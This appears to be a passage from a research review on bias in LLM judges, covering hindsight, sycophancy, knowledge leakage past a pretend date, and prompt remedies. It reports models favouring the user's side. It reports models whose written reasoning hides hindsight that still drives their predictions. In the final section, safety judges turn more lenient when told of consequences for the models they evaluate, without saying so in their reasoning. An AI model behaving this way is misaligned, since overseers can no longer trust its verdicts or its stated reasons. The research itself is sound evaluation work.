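The models were less willing to defer when the user had a stake. In 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over dishes, the prompts gave both sides' full accounts and varied which one was labelled as the user's. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when it was the user's. Telling it to ignore who the user was, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced this bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, a remaining share of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the bias to 5.94 logits against the user, a remaining share of about −0.6.

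GPT-4.1 agreed with a blinded copy of itself in 79% of cases when shown the copy's verdict. The rate was 83% when that verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but it is also possible that the user's identity made one verdict look more convincing than the other.

Either way, a developer can avoid the problem by using the copy's answer as the final one. If the result is in a known place, such as the last line of a memo, ordinary software can delete it before any model reads the memo. A model needs to do the redacting only when the result is scattered through the text, and someone should probably check its redactions, given how GPT-4.1 handled pronouns.

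### When the model learned the outcome in training

Deleting the result from the prompt hides it from a model only if the model didn't learn it in training. For example, a December 2019 memo recommending shares in a cruise line wouldn't mention the pandemic, but a present-day model has already learned about the pandemic, and so has every fresh copy of that model. The prompt can still tell the model to reason as of December 2019, which amounts to telling it to ignore everything that happened later.

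Testing this is difficult because there is no foresight condition. Nobody can ask the same model what it thought before training. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, first checked that a model knew a fact, then gave it a pretend date before the fact became public. If its answer still matched the later fact, they counted this as leakage. Three of their four tasks were:

- **Share prices:** predict the price of a large technology company's shares one year ahead. An answer within 3% of the real price counted as leakage.
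- **Events:** give the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, that happened a week, a month or a year after the pretend date.
- **Papers:** list notable computer science papers published before the pretend date. A paper published later counted as leakage.

The table shows the leakage rate when the prompt gave only a pretend date, followed by the rate when it also told the model not to use information from after that date.

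| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Events, one week later | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Events, one year later | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
| Papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction worked well for share prices but not for papers. A model can leave out later information only if it has learned when each piece became public, and it may have learned what a paper says but not the month it appeared. In the fourth task, writing facts about a Wikipedia topic, the instruction barely changed the leakage rates, which ranged from 10% to 21%.

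A low leakage rate does not mean that the model reasoned as it would have without the knowledge. With the instruction, GPT-4o's share price predictions differed from human analysts' forecasts by an average of $491, up from $72 without it. The model avoided the real prices partly by giving implausible ones. These models date from 2024, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

*ExAnte* mostly asks for the later fact directly, but a judge can use an outcome without stating it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested these two situations separately. Telling the model to pretend it was an earlier date worked about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about something that changed after that date, such as who is president. It worked 19.2% of the time when the later event only affected the answer. For example, a model reasoning as of 2018 should expect the Tokyo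 Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

Grading the cruise memo is more like the Olympics question, because the judge can find the memo's optimism careless without mentioning the pandemic. Models that reason before answering did better on these indirect questions, with success rates of about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that two recall-based prompts did better than direct or step-by-step prompting, with the largest gains on indirect questions.

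### Clean reasoning, informed forecasts

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what share of hindsight bias remains when models are told to ignore outcomes they learned in training. It tested nine models on about 475 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had been settled before the models' training data ended, and the rest were settled afterwards. It graded forecasts by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

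The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones (lower is better). Human forecasters' early predictions scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the newer questions weren't much harder. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 still left them with 52% of their advantage on the older questions. The share left was 9% for business questions and 67% for geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes wars and elections hard to set aside.

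Reasoning models kept more of the advantage than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't refer to later events. This seems to conflict with the Olympics result, where reasoning helped. The difference may be that a model can work out 2020 from the four-year cycle, which gives it another answer to use, but has no similar way to work out whether a ceasefire will hold.

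Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, found a similar gap between a model's written reasoning and its predictions. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked groups of five stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, a period that includes the pandemic crash. Telling it to use only information from before that period cut the proportion of its reasoning that relied on later information, weighted by influence on the prediction, from 17.1% to 3.4%. But the correlation between its rankings and the actual rankings barely fell, from 0.54 to 0.52.

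Zhang and colleagues also built a system that looks up when each claim became public, discards the late ones, and bases its prediction on the rest. Its correlation was 0.17. The system could also search the web, so the comparison isn't exact, but the instruction seems to have removed signs of hindsight from the explanation while leaving most of the hindsight in the prediction. Checking a judge's written reasons for hindsight could therefore miss hindsight that affects its judgment.

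### When a date is enough

A date alone can prompt a model to use what it knows about a period. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of American economic data from 2005 to 2026, each containing only figures available at the time. For each snapshot, a model proposed eight investment hypotheses and predicted whether prices would rise or fall. Jia compared how often the models predicted falls in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, and in 36 calm months.

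Adding the date to an undated snapshot widened that difference by 38.3 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 32.6 in Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.5 in GPT-5.5. All six models from 2026 showed a clear effect, while none of the three measurable models from 2024 did. Newer models are therefore not safer in this respect, though Jia couldn't establish whether the cause is how developers trained them or how recent their data are.

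Jia also put false dates on the data, and the pessimism largely followed them. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. The economic figures were the same in both calculations, so they can't explain this.

Not all of this is hindsight. In October 2008, people already knew about the financial crisis, and a date can legitimately remind a model of that. Jia describes the effect as knowledge of the period, which need not include the outcome. April 2020, for example, is one of the crisis months, although share prices had started to recover in late March. A model that relied on what happened next should have been more optimistic that month.

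The experiment didn't tell the model to ignore what it knew, so it is better evidence about blinding. Removing the date removes a cue, but the model still has the knowledge and may recognise the period. When Jia asked GPT-5.5 to date the undated snapshots, it named the right year for nearly all of those from before 2025. Yet adding the date still changed its predictions, so it apparently didn't make full use of this ability when predicting. Removing names and dates from an old memo can therefore help, even if a strong model could identify the company when asked.

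Complete blinding requires a judge whose training data end before the outcome. Li and colleagues likewise recommend testing forecasters only on questions settled after training. Developers' published cutoff dates are a rough guide. Jia estimated when models' knowledge ran out. For the seven models with official dates, the estimates ranged from eight months before the official date to one month after it, so it is sensible to leave a margin between the published cutoff and the outcome. A private decision is easier to handle. If the small shipping company never made the news, the model probably doesn't know about the loss, and deleting the sentence about it is enough.

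## Warnings, opposite-case prompts and stakes given to model judges

A developer can write each of the three human remedies into a prompt by warning the judge about a bias, asking it to consider the opposite, or telling it that something is at stake. Almost all tests of such prompts concern biases other than hindsight, such as a judge's tendency to follow an earlier score or to trust an answer that cites a study. These biases resemble hindsight bias in that the judge sees something that shouldn't affect its verdict, and the prompt is meant to cancel the effect. These tests can show whether a kind of instruction ever works on a judge and how it fails, but not how much of a harshness gap it would remove.

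### Accuracy, consistency and distance

Accuracy is how often a judge's verdict matches the right answer. Consistency is how often the verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Distance from the unbiased judgement is how far the verdict moves from the one the same judge gives without the irrelevant information, and the harshness gap is one such distance. A judge that gives every memo a 5 is perfectly consistent and has a harshness gap of zero, but its grades don't distinguish good memos from bad ones.

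Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, show that a judge's accuracy can change little even when many of its verdicts change. They had judges choose the better of two answers, then added a misleading cue, such as an invented citation in the worse answer. Two judges with 8 billion parameters each were right about 83% of the time on the original pairs. The cues turned 11% of one judge's correct verdicts wrong, and 23% of the other's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, because the cues turned 384 of its correct verdicts wrong but also turned 291 of its wrong verdicts right.

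Researchers also define consistency in different ways. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, count a verdict as consistent only if it is correct both with and without the cue, so their consistency score partly measures accuracy.

### A warning about earlier scores

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing a low score from an earlier attempt affects a judge's grading. Eight models graded 20 texts, including summaries and answers to factual questions, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave the previous attempt's score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models scored the same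 texts lower when shown the earlier score. The drop averaged 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

This resembles the shipping memo case, because news of an earlier failure lowers the grade of an unchanged text. But the judges didn't know that the earlier scores were random. A real score would be weak evidence about the text, so a small drop could be reasonable.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on one model, GPT-4.1, and one text, a summary about relativity. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment", and the other was an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. They tested each with and without an earlier score in the prompt.

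| Instruction | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Gap | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 1.48 |

Neither instruction reduced the gap. The warning raised the score from 3.82 to 4.04, which is above the pass mark, but it raised the score by about as much when there was no earlier score to disregard. An experimenter who compared 4.04 with the original 4.25 would calculate a remaining share of 0.47 and wrongly conclude that the warning had removed half of the bias.

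Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. With the warning, the new score was about the same whether the earlier one was 1 or 3.9, but still lower than when GPT-4.1 saw no earlier score. A warning about hindsight might similarly lead a judge to treat a small loss and a total loss alike but still be too harsh about both.

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories, including compliant and prohibited. On 219 messages that human reviewers had already labelled, adding a wrong label from a supposed earlier evaluation lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label.

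With the warning, the label still changed some of GPT-4.1's answers, though accuracy stayed equal. GPT-4.1 classified 163 messages correctly without the label, and switched to the wrong label on 7 of these when shown it. Changes in the other direction offset these. Without the warning, it switched on 17 of 167. On another 222 messages, which an older system had misclassified, showing GPT-4.1 the old label made it repeat the mistake 15.8 points more often without the warning and 7.7 points more often with it, so the remaining share of the effect is about 0.49.

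### Naming the bias

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had more success with warnings that named and described a bias. In their test of authority bias, a judge chooses between two answers to a factual question, a correct one without citations and a wrong one that cites invented research. For example, one wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%. The researchers warned the judge that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, and that an answer without citations may still be right.

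The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer. In the last column, the judge criticised its own first verdict and then decided again.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Bias named in advance | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Naming the bias was less useful elsewhere. Across three judges and seven biases, it improved the result in 13 of 21 cases and worsened it by less than two points in 7.

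Even the large gains on authority bias may not reflect better judgement. In every pair, the answer with citations was wrong, so a judge could score 100% by rejecting any answer with citations without assessing its content. Similarly, if every failed decision in a test of hindsight warnings was sound, a judge that gave full marks whenever it saw a failure would appear free of hindsight bias. Yin and colleagues also didn't run the pairs without the invented citations, so it is unclear how many of Gemma's original errors the citations caused.

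Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit when they told an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, to avoid specific biases. In their test for verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers, the right answer is a bare number and the wrong one is a full worked solution. The instruction raised accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6%. When Yin and colleagues reused this test on three newer models, naming the bias raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 1.2 points and slightly lowered that of the other two.

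### Why one warning worked and another failed

The citation test had a correct answer that the judge might already know, so a judge that discounted the paper by "Sokolov et al." could still rely on its own knowledge of phones. The summary had no correct score, so a judge that tried to set the earlier score aside had no similar knowledge to help it choose between 4.0 and 4.5. The business messages fit this explanation, since they had correct labels and the warning helped GPT-4.1 there.

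The wording differed too. Yin and colleagues explained why citations shouldn't count, while Kapetanovic and colleagues mostly gave an order. Explaining the reason may work better than giving an order, as it seemed to with mock jurors, but no one has compared the two on the same judge and task.

The studies also used different measures. Yin and colleagues counted correct choices when the cue was present, so a warning that reversed the bias would have counted as a success. Kapetanovic and colleagues compared each score with the same judge's score without the cue, so a reversal would have shown up as overcorrection.

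An investment memo has no answer key, so it is more like the summary than the question about phones. The poor result for the summary is therefore more relevant, although it comes from a single text and an old model. The decision-quality note in *Lessons from Luck*, which dealt with luck directly, also had mixed results.

Adding more reasoning to a warning may not help. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several remedies across five judges and reports that forcing step-by-step reasoning was the best single remedy for three of them on the LLMBar test set. For GPT-4.1 and the summary, it made the gap worse. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring, the pull of a number in the prompt on a model's estimate. Asking the model to restate the number before answering reduced anchoring on all five test items, but five items are too few for a reliable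 result, and one model shifted the other way. The equivalent for hindsight would be to have the judge write down the outcome before grading, which is almost the opposite of telling it to ignore the outcome.

### Judges that criticise their own verdicts

Yin and colleagues tested self-criticism, in which the judge gives a verdict, the same model examines that verdict for signs of a named bias, and the judge decides again after reading the analysis. This did better than the ordinary prompt in 20 of 21 cases. On the verbosity test, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%. Naming the bias in advance instead lowered accuracy to 75.4%.

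In the authority test, self-criticism corrected 28 of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, while an advance warning that named the bias corrected 62. One question asked what link a paper by Wakefield on autism had confirmed, and the judge chose the answer that cited the paper as having documented a link with vaccination. In its critique, the model identified the paper as fraudulent but concluded that the judge was unbiased because it had chosen the answer for its relevance. The instructions for the critique may have contributed to such misses, because they allowed a finding of bias only on clear evidence.

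Hindsight bias could escape a critique in the same way. A judge that marks down the shipping memo after the loss can usually find a real weakness to cite, such as a thin analysis of the company's debts. The critique might then attribute the lower grade to that weakness, even if the judge would have overlooked it without the loss. Some of Baron and Hershey's students also misjudged whether results had affected their ratings.

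For several biases, a critique prompt that asked Claude Opus 4.6 about "any systematic bias" worked about as well as one that named the bias. For verbosity it did worse, reaching 94.8% compared with 98.6%. It made almost no difference whether the prompt attributed the first verdict to the same model or to another one. Yin and colleagues didn't test a second attempt with no mention of bias, so some of the improvement could come from reconsidering the question.

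Yang and colleagues used a separate model, trained to detect bias, as the critic. GPT-4o's accuracy on the verbosity test rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's classification of its verdict as biased or unbiased, and to 91.2% when it also received the detector's reasoning. That reasoning compares the two answers, so it may improve the judge's mathematics as well as reduce its bias.

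### Considering the opposite

No one appears to have published a test in which a model judge must give reasons why the result could have been different before grading a decision. The closest evidence concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's current idea. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised for people in 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It tries to find the rule by proposing other sets of three and being told whether each fits.

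In one game, the numbers are 12, −36 and −36, and the rule is that all three are even. A model might guess that the second and third numbers must be equal, then try 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. Both sets fit the rule, so neither shows the model that its guess is wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted two remedies from research on people:

- **Opposite feature:** the model picks a feature of the example, imagines a set that is "opposite with respect to that feature", and tests it. In the game above, it might try three numbers that are all different.
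- **Two rules:** the model looks for one rule that describes the sets that fit and another that describes the sets that don't.

The prompts' effects depended on whether the models reasoned before answering. For the six configurations that did, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the opposite-feature prompt and to 57% with the two-rule prompt. For the five that didn't, the opposite-feature prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%. Both prompts made every reasoning configuration test a larger share of sets that contradicted its current guess.

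Training can also teach a model the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers it had given to the opposite-feature prompt, then tested it on difficult mathematics problems, allowing up to five further attempts at each one it got wrong. It solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% before the training.

These results are weak evidence about grading. In the game, the model chooses what to test and immediately learns whether it was right, while nobody can tell a judge whether the shipping investment might have paid off. The success rate measures accuracy, and the game has no equivalent of a foresight judgement to measure hindsight bias against. But the opposite-feature prompt resembles the versions of "consider the opposite" that worked in people, because the model has to produce a specific alternative.

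A judge might also overcorrect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models gave too much weight to advice that opposed their first answer, but not to advice that supported it. A judge that has just written two reasons why the investment could have succeeded might give those reasons too much weight and score the memo above its foresight grade.

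### Promised tips and threats

The idea of offering a model money spread through social media. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested it on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by ending prompts with a promise of a $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 tip "for a perfect response", or by saying there would be no tip. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, later found that neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect on how well models answered difficult academic questions. Performance on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but there was no reliable way to predict which ones would benefit. Someone who tries a tip on a few questions could therefore easily conclude that it works.

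Promising a model a tip is only loosely comparable to offering people a prize in a psychology experiment. A student competing for 25 marks can expect the winners to get the money, and can choose to try harder. A model receives nothing, and the developer's settings largely determine how much it reasons. The promise is part of the prompt, and can affect the answer only through patterns the model learned in training. Training rewards are a closer equivalent, because they depend on the model's answers and change its later behaviour.

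The failure of tips is therefore weak evidence about whether real rewards could make a judge less biased. Even among people, cash prizes seemed to help mainly those who had an earlier estimate to recall, and a judge reading a memo for the first time has no such estimate.

### Consequences for the model being judged

Stakes can also concern someone other than the judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 responses from other models as safe or unsafe. The prompt was either neutral or included one of three consequences for the models under evaluation: retraining for low scores, permanent removal for low scores, or release to millions of users for high scores. They compared each verdict with the same judge's verdict under the neutral prompt, which directly measured how much the stated consequence changed the verdicts.

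The largest change Gupta and colleagues highlight was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on responses that were harmful in subtle ways. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The researchers had expected that prompt to make judges stricter. They had expected the threat of removal to produce the most leniency, but it lowered the rate by only 2.3 points.

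The overall pattern is less clear than that example suggests, because the effect has a consistent direction on only one of the two sets of safety prompts. Each set has 36 comparisons, one for every combination of judge, response type and consequence. On HarmBench, judges became more lenient in 30 comparisons and stricter in 3. On WildGuard, they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13.

For a judge of human decisions, the equivalent would be telling it that an analyst's job depends on the grade. This might make the judge more lenient after a loss without making it any better at ignoring the loss. Fischhoff's closest test was telling volunteers that their answers were extremely important, which made almost no difference to their hindsight bias.

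Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words related to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements. If that count is right, checking a judge's reasoning would not reveal this influence, as Zhang and colleagues found with hindsight in stock predictions. But the search may have been faulty, because its terms included "production" and "consequence", which should appear by chance somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.
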